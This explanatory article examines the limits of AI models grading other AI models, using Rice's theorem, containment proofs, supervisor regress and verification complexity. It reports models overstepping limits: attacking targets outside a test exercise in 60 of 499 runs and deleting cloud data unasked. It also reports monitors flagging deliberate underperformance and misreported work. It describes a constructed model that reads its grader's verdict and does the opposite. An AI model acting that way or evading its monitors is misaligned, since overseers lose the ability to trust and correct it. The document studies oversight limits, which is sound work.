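# Limits of grading AI models with other models

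## What it means for one model to grade another

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use other language models to check them. One model, the grader, reads what another model, the evaluated model, wrote or did and returns a score or a label, such as honest or deceptive, harmful or harmless, or inside or outside its instructions. Researchers also call the grader a judge, an evaluator or a verifier, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed the Claude model released in September 2026, and a separate judge model scored the results on several dozen dimensions.

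Suppose a grader reads 10,000 transcripts of a new model at work, each the full record of one session, and flags none of them. Someone concludes that the model is safe. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- The transcript claim: each of these 10,000 transcripts is harmless.
- The rate claim: on inputs like these, the model seldom does harm, say in fewer than one session in a thousand.
- The universal claim: the model never does harm, whatever anyone gives it to do.

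The transcript claim concerns documents that already exist. It is false only if the grader missed something, which anyone with enough patience could check by rereading them. The rate claim also covers sessions that nobody has run yet. It depends on the 10,000 transcripts resembling those sessions, so it can be false even if every transcript is clean. The universal claim covers every possible input, so a model that does harm once in a million sessions refutes it, even though that model would satisfy almost any rate claim a developer would want to make.

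For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in simulation, and had a monitoring model rate any misconduct from 0 to 4. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above, a level that includes deleting cloud data without asking. None were at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The rate of these flags was 0.063%, against 0.135% for the preceding model. OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from outside customers' use. In another test, the model never attacked a decoy that the testers had planted, but OpenAI writes that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use.

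The caution was warranted, because the same card also reports simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The model went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card therefore reports a rate of zero on one set of inputs and 12% on another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Strictly, this only compares it with other models, and the best-behaved model in the world may still misbehave every day, but few readers will take the claim so strictly.

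### How a grader reaches a verdict

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic grader as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. In practice, C is a prompt that states the task and the rule, often with a rubric (a list of criteria with levels or points for each) and sometimes with a reference answer. The grader model has only x, C and what it learned in training to go on. Two teams that use the same model with different rubrics are therefore using different graders, and an error rate measured for one may not hold for the other.

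*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced three grading formats. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt. On a small set of mathematics gradings, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since 6 models make 15 pairs and 60 models make 1,770. Single-answer grading doesn't require comparing every pair, but its scores may shift when someone replaces the grader with a newer model.

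For safety, a worse drawback of pairwise comparison is that it only ranks the models. If a grader prefers model A's conduct to model B's in every pair, both may still be dangerous. A rubric at least ties the verdict to a stated criterion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) draws this contrast for examination answers and has the grader award points against defined levels instead of choosing a favourite. But single scores do not always have an absolute meaning either. Anthropic's judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages then depend on the mix of scenarios, and the company considers them useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

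Somebody also has to decide which scores count as a flag. OpenAI's headline figure counts only severity 3 and above. The monitor flagged another 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2, which covers lapses such as overstated confidence. The same run therefore gives no flags, 34 flags or more than 7,000, depending on the threshold. A claim that the grader flagged nothing has no definite meaning unless it comes with the threshold used.

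The practice spread because human labels are slow and expensive, and because an early comparison found that model grades agreed well with them. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which answers they preferred from six chatbots to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time on first-turn answers, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. The paper "largely neglects safety", though Zheng and colleagues expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness. Later work, including *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), has measured how graders fail at judging these qualities, but developers adopted model graders before those measurements were available. You and colleagues find that model verdicts are used to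 rank models, filter training data and provide the reward signal in training. Anthropic has included tests scored by a judge model in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### What the grader can see

A grader given a fixed set of transcripts sees only outputs, so it cannot ask follow-up questions or look at anything the transcripts leave out. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed, the files might show otherwise, but the grader cannot check them. You et al. call such a grader passive, in contrast to graders that run code, query databases or look up sources before they decide.

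A monitor can be given all of a transcript or only part of it. Many current models write out a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer or act. OpenAI tests one monitor that gets the inputs and this reasoning, another that gets the inputs and the actions, and a third that gets everything; it uses the last in production. The choice matters when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A monitor can hardly distinguish deliberate failure from lack of ability by the actions alone, but the reasoning may reveal the intent if the model writes it down.

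A grader that chooses its own inputs is better placed to find problems because it can search for them. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, a researcher describes a situation in plain language, an auditor model plays it out with the evaluated model over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcripts and passes the most worrying ones to people. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the tester can query the system and study its answers but cannot look inside. Sampling cannot efficiently cover such a large space of inputs, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes, so what a test finds depends on what its designer thought to try.

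*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) and gradients (how the output responds to small changes), along with the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access gives part of this. The paper puts training data, documentation and the developer's internal findings in a separate category, outside-the-box access. Stronger access allows stronger attacks and a closer diagnosis of what went wrong. Testers from outside the company seldom get white-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often have only black-box access, and that is at the developer's discretion.

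Full access does not, in general, settle the universal claim. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who knows the rule, may read the program's code and has unlimited time. Even this gatekeeper faces an obstacle, which Pérez-Acle describes as "computational, not informational".

### Behaviour and code

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program does. One example, from *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), is "This agent stays within its refund limit". A syntactic property depends on how the program is written, whether a person wrote it or training produced it. "This program is under 500 lines long" is syntactic, and a machine can check it by counting the lines.

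Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the file of weights but none of the outputs. A syntactic property, such as "the first number in the file is positive", may therefore change, while every semantic property stays the same. Safety and honesty, in the sense that matters to users, are semantic properties. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), safety concerns what the system does and not its source code. Safety and honesty are also non-trivial, which *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines as holding for some programs and failing for others. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide such a property for all programs.

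### The vocabulary of verdicts

A question about programs is *decidable* if some procedure always stops with the correct answer. Pérez-Acle's running example is a program that must never open a safe. Whether it opens the safe within its first thousand steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and check.

Whether the program *ever* opens the safe is only *confirmable*. A procedure can run the program and return yes once the safe opens, and that answer is always correct. If the safe stays shut, the procedure may run forever without reaching an answer. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm that is conclusive when it sounds but not when it is silent.

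When a model grader flags nothing, there may still be a problem, as with Pérez-Acle's alarm. But Pérez-Acle's alarm is conclusive when raised because it comes with evidence that a machine can check, whereas a language model's flag is an opinion that may be wrong. OpenAI notes that its severity-4 label has so far appeared only as a false alarm or in synthetic tests of the monitor.

A grader is *sound* if it never approves a model that violates the rule, even one that leaks passwords in response to just one odd prompt in a billion. A grader is *complete* if it never refuses a model that satisfies the rule, such as a harmless model that answers toxicology students' questions about poisons. A grader can achieve either property alone without examining any model, by refusing them all to be sound or approving them all to be complete. *Intent-Driven Computing* points out that, for behavioural properties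 of arbitrary programs, no analysis can be sound, complete and guaranteed to stop.

Unlike soundness and completeness, which are all-or-nothing, sensitivity and specificity come in degrees, and researchers can measure them on cases whose true labels they know. *Sensitivity* is the share of true violations that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the grader flags 80 of those and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 99%. More than half of its 179 flags are still false alarms, because clean transcripts are so much more common.

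Developers deliberately trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic built a classifier to detect training episodes in which a model's final report contradicts what it did, and tuned it to flag only clear-cut cases. It flagged 0.18% of episodes on one shared set of training environments. A classifier tuned this way will miss less clear cases, so the figure is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of how often the model misreports its work.

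The same goes for the 10,000 clean transcripts. A grader that never flags anything has 100% specificity and zero sensitivity, and it would have returned the same report. If the transcripts contained a single violation, a grader with 80% sensitivity would have a 20% chance of missing it.

A grader's known sensitivity bears directly on the transcript claim, and it helps support the rate claim if the transcripts are a fair sample of the sessions in question. The universal claim requires a sound verdict on everything the model could ever do, which a grader does not provide by catching 99.9% of the violations in a test set.

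## Why no program can judge the behaviour of every other program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, applies to any rule about behaviour that some programs follow and others break. No grader can take the code of an arbitrary program and always stop with the correct verdict on whether that program follows the rule.

A program here means anything a general-purpose computer could run with as much time and memory as it needs. All programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with φₓ standing for the function that program x computes. This function has no value on inputs where the program runs forever. A semantic property is a set P of such functions, and program x has the property when φₓ is in P. If at least one computable function is in P and at least one is not, the set of all x with φₓ in P is undecidable.

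### The proof

Rice's theorem rests on a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing proved in 1936: no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose such a procedure, D, existed. We could then write a program G that takes a number n, uses D to find out whether program n halts on input n, and does the opposite. G loops forever if D answers "halts" and stops if D answers "runs forever". G is a program, so it has a number too. When G runs on its own number, it does the opposite of what D answers about it. D is therefore wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct.

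Now suppose that a grader J reads the code of any program, always stops, and correctly reports whether the program ever deletes the user's files. Anyone could use J to find out whether an arbitrary program M halts on an input w:

1. Write a new program, H, that first runs M on w in isolation, where M cannot touch any files. If that run ends, H deletes the user's files.
2. H therefore deletes the files exactly when M halts on w.
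3. Give J the code of H, without running it. If J reports that H deletes files, M halts on w. If J reports that H never does, M runs forever.

A program can write H for any M and w, so J would solve the halting problem in every case. No program can do that, so J does not exist.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the proof for any non-trivial semantic property, of which deleting files is one example. Take a program that never outputs anything. If it has the property, some program q lacks it, and if it lacks the property, some program q has it. Let H run M on w and then behave like q. If M halts, H behaves like q; if M runs forever, H stays silent forever. A correct verdict on H would again reveal whether M halts. A silent program never lies and never helps anyone, so q can be a program that lies when the property is honesty,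 and one that helps someone when the property is helpfulness.

### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument. It describes a model M′ that contains a complete copy of the verifier that grades it. M′ acts exactly like a well-behaved model M on every input except one, on which it runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", M′ returns a forbidden output. If the verdict is "misaligned", it returns an acceptable one. The verdict is therefore wrong in both cases, and comparing M′ with M on any other input would show no difference.

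A program can contain its own code without circularity. Programmers write quines, which are programs that print their own source, for fun, and Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own code in any computation. Melo and colleagues point out that on an ordinary computer, the program could simply copy the part of memory that holds it.

The argument assumes the grader always returns a verdict. Pérez-Acle covers graders that may search forever. Suppose a grader approves a program only after finding a certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound grader can never accept such a certificate, because q would then open the safe, making the approval wrong. So q searches forever and never opens the safe, but the grader never approves it even though it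 is safe.

If the part of the grader that checks certificates is n bits long, q is only a fixed number of bits longer. Each grader therefore fails on some program of about its own size, which a programmer can construct from the grader's code. Adding q to a list of known exceptions fixes only that failure, because the amended grader is a new program with a new q.

### Learned and randomised graders

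A language model with fixed weights is a program because it takes in numbers, does arithmetic on them and outputs numbers. The proofs don't depend on how the grader works or who made it, so they apply to a trained grader as well as to one that a person wrote.

A search for a proof can avoid ever giving a wrong answer by running on without one. A learned grader lacks this option. A language model computes each word-piece in a fixed number of steps, and developers cap the number of word-pieces it may produce, so it always stops. If it always gives a verdict when it stops, some of its verdicts must be wrong. In Pérez-Acle's words, a learned classifier "must err or abstain on some plan of its own size".

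The argument holds even if the grader is a language model that can't read the whole program because the copy of its own weights inside is too long. A grader that reads only the first part of the file and then gives a verdict is still a program, so M′ can run the same shortened reading on itself and do the opposite. A grader can avoid the error by declining to answer, but then it gives no verdict.

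Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same grader can give different verdicts on the same transcript. Pérez-Acle shows that this randomness does not help. Suppose a randomised grader is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, and treat its randomness as a series of coin flips. A second grader can then simulate the first for one step with every possible result of one flip, then for two steps with every possible result of two flips, and so on, each time calculating what share of the runs have returned "safe" and what share "unsafe". It returns the first label whose share passes one half. This label is always correct, because the correct label's share rises towards a limit of at least 2/3 and the wrong label's share never exceeds 1/3. The second grader would therefore always stop and always be right without using randomness, which Rice's theorem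 rules out.

The procedure is impractical, since forty coin flips require about a trillion runs, but the proof only requires that it exist. The proof holds for any fixed probability above one half. A majority vote over many samples doesn't avoid the result, because the vote is itself a randomised grader.

The result rules out a grader that is reliable on *every* program, but it allows for one that is right 99% of the time on the models that companies build. Whether a particular grader is that accurate has to be measured.

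### Which half of the question is out of reach

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure settles every case, but it leaves open whether the trouble lies in catching violations or in clearing compliant programs. For three kinds of rule, Pérez-Acle proved in November 2026 which of these can be done:

| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: the program never opens the safe | Yes | No |
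| Confidentiality: it publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives | No | No |
| Response: every customer eventually gets an answer | No | No |

As the first section explained, if a program opens the safe, we can confirm this by watching it run, and watching longer catches more violations. Suppose another procedure could confirm every case in which a program never opens the safe. We could then run both procedures side by side on any program, and exactly one would eventually answer. That would decide the question for all programs, which is impossible, so no procedure can confirm every such case.

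Confidentiality is harder to judge because checking it means comparing two runs. Suppose one program runs M on w and, if M halts, publishes its secret. It complies exactly when M runs forever, so no procedure can confirm every compliant program. A second program publishes a zero at once when given the first memo. When given the second memo, it runs M on w and publishes the same zero only if M halts. If M never halts, the second report stays blank and the two reports differ. This program leaks exactly when M runs forever, so no procedure can confirm every leak either.

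Some leaks are still easy to confirm, because the two reports have different words in the same place. The hard cases are those where one report has so far stopped short of the other, since nobody can tell whether the shorter report is finished or just slow. Pérez-Acle's definition ignores how long each publication takes. A stricter definition that counted time would pose a different question.

For the response rule, suppose the program handles customer n's request by running M on w for n steps. If M has halted by then, the program loops forever; otherwise it answers. Every customer gets an answer exactly when M never halts. No program can confirm every violation either. Suppose the program instead runs M on w for every customer and answers only once M halts. Then the customers never get an answer exactly when M never halts. Watching a customer wait can't prove a violation, because the answer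 may come at the next step.

### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also gives a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. A finite record lists some events observed on a finite number of inputs, such as "on input 0, the program opened the safe". A class of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can generate a list of finite records such that the programs in the class are exactly those that match at least one record.

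A confirmable class must therefore meet two conditions. First, once a program has qualified, nothing it does later can disqualify it. Second, every member must qualify after a finite amount of behaviour on finitely many inputs. "Has opened the safe" meets both conditions. "Never opens the safe" fails because a program that has left the safe closed for a year can still open it tomorrow. "Answers every customer" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many customers.

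This gives a quick test of what a finite record can establish about a program. The record can never establish that the program falls on the same side of a rule as a silent program, one that never does anything visible, because every program looks silent until its first visible act. A silent program tells no lies and leaks no passwords, so "never lies" and "never leaks passwords" cannot be confirmed, even if a perfect judge rates each statement and message as it appears.

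Reading the code helps a grader judge some programs. A program with no instruction for opening the safe cannot open it, and the grader can check that at a glance. But no method, whether it reads the code, runs it or does both, can confirm every program that keeps the rule without also confirming some that break it.

One observation can confirm that a program follows a rule if the rule requires a visible act instead of forbidding one. Pérez-Acle's examples include "calls the audit hook on input 0", which means that the program must notify an auditing routine when it receives a particular input. But such a rule doesn't forbid harm, so a model that follows it may still do harm later.

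### The Goldbach program

All the programs so far contain an arbitrary computation or a copy of the grader, so they may look like tricks. Pérez-Acle gives a short program with neither. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checking whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't.

The program checks whether each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, starting with 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that they all are. The program is safe if and only if he was right, and nobody knew whether he was when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared. Mathematicians have checked every even number below 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception. At a billion even numbers a second, the program would take more than sixty years to get past those numbers, so it would pass any shorter test.

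A grader can read this program in full. Watching it run for long enough would reveal a violation if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but if the conjecture is true, only a proof of it would confirm that the program complies.

In September 2026, a user working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. We now know that a program that opens the safe at the first exception to this weaker statement will never open it. Its code is almost the same as the Goldbach program's, but the proof does not settle whether the Goldbach program will ever open the safe.

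### From programs to AI systems

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). It considers a superintelligent machine running a program R on data D, where D describes the state of the world. Containing the machine requires two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether the run will harm humans, and Control(R, D) blocks the run if so and allows it otherwise. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a machine T on an input I and then carries out a harmful action. To judge HaltHarm, Harm would have to determine whether T halts on I, which is the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist, so containment in this strict sense is impossible.

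To extend the argument to AI, the paper also assumes that a superintelligence can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. It concludes that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem. The Max Planck Society's press release has a much bolder title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, argues that a containment algorithm would be unusable because nobody could tell whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain one. But an operator can set a deadline and refuse every program the algorithm hasn't cleared by then. This blocks some harmless programs and lets no harmful ones through, provided that the algorithm never clears a harmful one.

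Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could decide whether a machine is superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that a machine has a given trait. The objection has some force for a trait like intelligence, because Rice's theorem applies only once somebody has shown that the trait depends only on the function a machine computes. It weakens the argument about harm less, because HaltHarm links that question directly to the halting problem and needs only one specified harmful act.

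The version by Melo and colleagues is closer to how developers use graders. They assume a judge function that correctly labels any single input and output pair "aligned" or "not aligned", which no model grader achieves today. They prove that, even with this judge, no verifier can decide for an arbitrary model whether its outputs would satisfy the judge on *every* input. A perfect grader of single answers would therefore settle the transcript claim from the first section but would not provide a general procedure for settling the universal claim.

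They call "arbitrary" the key word in their result, and they propose building models from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify finished ones. They also show that the difficulty can easily return when a model runs in a loop. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, so a judge can examine each of its answers. But if the same model acts, reads the result and acts again until it marks the task as done, nothing guarantees that the system ever stops. Coding agents work this way, though usually with a limit on the number of rounds.

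### Supervisors of supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita argued that using AI systems to watch other AI systems leads to an endless chain of watchers. If a simple checker cannot certify a general AI system, a second AI system could watch the first, but a third would then have to watch the second, and so on.

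Let Φ be the rule that a self-rewriting system uses to turn each version of itself into the next. Suppose that each new version's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the version before it, and that Φ sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Whether Φ preserves a program's safety status is then a semantic property of the program and, under mild conditions, a non-trivial one. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this property for all programs.

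Gumbau Mezquita then considers supervisors that are themselves supervised, and argues that a supervisor must be able to carry out any computation to judge everything a general system might do. If it also rewrites itself, nobody can certify in advance that it will remain a good supervisor. The supervisor above it has the same problem, so however many levels are added, the system at the top is unchecked.

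Supervisors need to be general and self-modifying only if each must be able to judge any system it is given. Without that requirement, one level of supervision can be enough. In proof-carrying code, the supervised system must attach a formal proof of safety to each action it proposes, and the supervisor only checks the proof. A proof checker is a small, fixed program that always stops, and people can inspect it line by line. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and accepts that the checker stays fast. However, the supervised system must forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

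The proof also assumes that if no algorithm can decide for all supervisors which ones stay reliable, then no algorithm can certify that a particular supervisor does. This does not follow, because an undecidable class can contain many members that are easy to certify. For example, a supervisor with frozen weights is easy to certify as far as self-modification goes, since its next version is identical to its current one.

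Gumbau Mezquita has a separate argument against supervisors weaker than the systems they watch. If a supervisor looks only at behaviour on a fixed, finite set of inputs, some possible change will affect only an input outside the set, and the supervisor will miss it. The argument is correct and applies to a grader that reads transcripts, but not to a checker that reads code or proofs, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

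The endless regress of graders checking graders fairly describes what happens when the only check on one language model is another, but it is not a theorem about supervision in general. Nobody has a proof that the top model's grades are correct, and putting another model above it only adds more unproven grades. People can end the regress with outside evidence, for instance by labelling a sample of cases themselves and measuring how often the top grader gets them wrong.

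### All programs and this program

The main objection to this argument is that nobody needs to judge every program, since a developer wants to know about one particular model. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, even though Rice's theorem is true. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

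People often overlook that Rice's theorem still allows proofs about specific programs. In an online discussion titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, the opening post takes the theorem to mean that one agent could never learn another's decision procedure by reading its code. The replies point out the mistake, and one adds that some programming languages, such as Coq, only accept programs that the computer can show will halt. Such a language rejects some programs that would in fact halt, but for most purposes programmers can live with that.

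The objection is right. In fact, undecidability never applies to a single yes-or-no question. One of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", correctly answers whether the Goldbach program is safe. Nobody knows which, because nobody has a proof, but no theorem so far rules one out. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are spread out, was in the same position until recently. It can be restated as the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never succeeds, so it has a safe-opening program of its own. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in roughly 17 million lines of code. The Riemann program is now certifiably safe, but the certificate came from a proof about one particular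 question, not from a general procedure.

A single program can still defeat a particular method of proof. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and opens the safe if it finds a contradiction. It never opens the safe, because there is no contradiction to find. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this program never opens the safe. Someone working in a stronger system can prove it, so the program is not unverifiable in general.

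Defenders of the impossibility results have a better reply. Unlike a program with no input, a single AI model takes inputs from an open-ended world, and those inputs can contain programs. HaltHarm, for example, is a fixed two-line program, and all the difficulty of judging it comes from its input. Even a grader built only for HaltHarm, with years to study it, could not determine for every input whether that input leads to harm.

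Predicting the behaviour of a single coding agent can come close to being this hard. Suppose a user asks the agent to run a script and then delete a folder once the script has finished. If the agent carries out every such request, predicting for each one whether the folder will survive means solving the halting problem. Considering one model with fixed weights instead of all programs therefore does not remove the obstacle if the model will run anything a user gives it for as long as it takes.

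The reply, though, applies only to predictions for each input. The universal claim about the same agent, "this agent never deletes a folder", is easy to refute, because the agent deletes the folder when the script is one line long. For a fixed agent, the universal claim would be hard to settle only if the agent's behaviour depended on an unsolved problem, as the Goldbach program's does.

The reply also assumes that the agent both runs arbitrary code and acts on the result. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence would do both, but CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't seem to require them. It is simpler still to take away the permission to delete, because the folder is then safe whatever the script does and nobody has to predict the script's behaviour.

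CSER cautions that a model's behaviour can be predictable in principle without being predictable in practice, and considers the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk. Nobody has the kind of proof for a large language model that exists for the one-line program. This is because the model's weights are numbers produced by training, and "honest" and "harmless" have no agreed formal definitions, not because of Rice's theorem.

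The theorem does rule out a grader whose approval alone establishes the universal claim for any model it examines. A developer who wants to make that claim about a model needs an argument about that particular model, such as a proof or the fact that the model lacks a necessary permission.

How the evaluated model was produced also matters. Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be rare among random programs and certain among those written against the gatekeeper. A model trained with graders' verdicts as a reward fits neither case. Its training can favour whatever the grader approves of, including the grader's mistakes, but doesn't produce a program that reads its verdict and does the opposite.

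The programs in this section have no limit on running time or memory. Real agents have limits on both, so a correct verdict on their behaviour can always be computed in principle, though this may take a lot of time and memory.

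## Finite models: exact verdicts exist but can cost too much to compute

A deployed language model is finite. Its weights have a fixed precision, it can process only a fixed number of word-pieces at a time (its context window), and it runs on machines with limited memory. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 word-pieces. That number is vast but finite, and every run stops, so a developer could in principle run the model on every prompt, check every possible answer, and reach a verdict that is always correct.

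This is a stronger reply to undecidability than pointing out that some individual programs have safety proofs, because a single procedure works for every model of a given size, whoever built it. The only condition is that a machine can check each answer against the rule, as it can with "never outputs this password".

The reply gets weaker when the model becomes an agent. An agent that can write notes to a file and read them back can remember more than its context window holds. If it also had unlimited time to run code and unlimited storage, it could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply in full. Real disks fill up, so the agent is still finite, but its memory now includes the disk, and a one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits. If the agent can rent more storage or leave data on other people's servers, nobody can say how big the finite system is.

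Developers can restore a known limit by capping storage, running time and the number of rounds. Pérez-Acle's first question about any real system is whether the agent can submit code in a general-purpose language with no fixed bound on how long it runs. If there is a bound, the rule changes from "never opens the safe" to "doesn't open the safe before the deadline". That is enough for most purposes, provided the agent hasn't started something elsewhere that keeps running after the deadline.

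### The budget theorem

Running a program for a fixed number of steps, T, shows whether it opens the safe within those steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can read the code and answer sooner for every program while always being right. For each T, there is a short program on which an always-correct checker must spend about T steps.

The proof gives the self-referential program from the previous section a deadline of T steps. The program, d, runs the checker D on d's own code and the number T, then does the opposite of D's verdict. As before, any verdict that leaves d time to act is wrong. But if D takes nearly all of the T steps, d is still running D at the deadline. The safe is therefore closed at step T, and D can correctly answer "permitted".

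D can therefore be right about d only by being slow. In symbols, if D takes t steps to judge d, then

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here ℓ is the length of the input that D reads, g is the slowdown from running one program inside another, and c and c₀ are constants that don't depend on T. On an idealised ordinary computer g is linear, so t must be at least a fixed fraction of T, apart from small corrections.

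The program d can be short because it contains T as a number rather than as T instructions. A trillion takes only 40 bits to write, so a program a few dozen bits longer than a fixed template can make the checker run for roughly a trillion steps. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

A gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can't touch anything outside, and block the forbidden action if it comes up. Any check of the code beforehand that is faster than this by more than a constant factor on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

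The program's author might be able to do the long computation once and hand over a short certificate, but nobody knows whether this is always possible. Pérez-Acle points out that if short, quickly checkable certificates existed for both verdicts, every problem a computer can solve in exponential time would have solutions that a computer can check quickly, which is also an open question.

The theorem also shows how much computation the finiteness reply can require. A program with m bits of memory, counting its place in the code, can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it receives no new input, then within 2ᵐ steps it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats itself forever. So if it has kept the safe closed for 2ᵐ steps, it will never open it. A checker can therefore decide whether the program will ever open the safe, but by the theorem with T = 2ᵐ, a checker that is always correct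 needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose code is only about m bits long. A gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, but even for m = 100, 2ᵐ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The checker D also needs memory. If D could work in much less than m bits, a program with m bits of memory would have room to run a copy of D and then do the opposite of its verdict. An always-correct checker for programs of this size must therefore use more than m bits minus an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code. So a monitor with much less memory than the model it watches can't be right about every program that would fit in that model's memory.

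As with Rice's theorem, that doesn't mean it is wrong about this particular model. Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem doesn't cover average running time or sound checkers that may decline to answer.

### Checking one neural network

The budget theorem is about programs that run for a long time on one input. With a neural network, each run is short, but there are too many inputs to try. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether any input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits, such as a range of dangerous outputs, is NP-complete.

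NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", where each x is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network. For the condition above, a ReLU computes

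y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

which is 1 if at least one x is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Where a condition contains "not x", the network uses 1 − x. It then adds up the y values. With 50 conditions, the output reaches 50 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. A further step in the proof covers networks whose inputs can be any number between 0 and 1.

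The difference between catching violations and clearing compliant programs also applies to finite models. One bad input proves a violation, and anybody can check it by running the network once. No known kind of proof is comparably short for every network that has no bad input.

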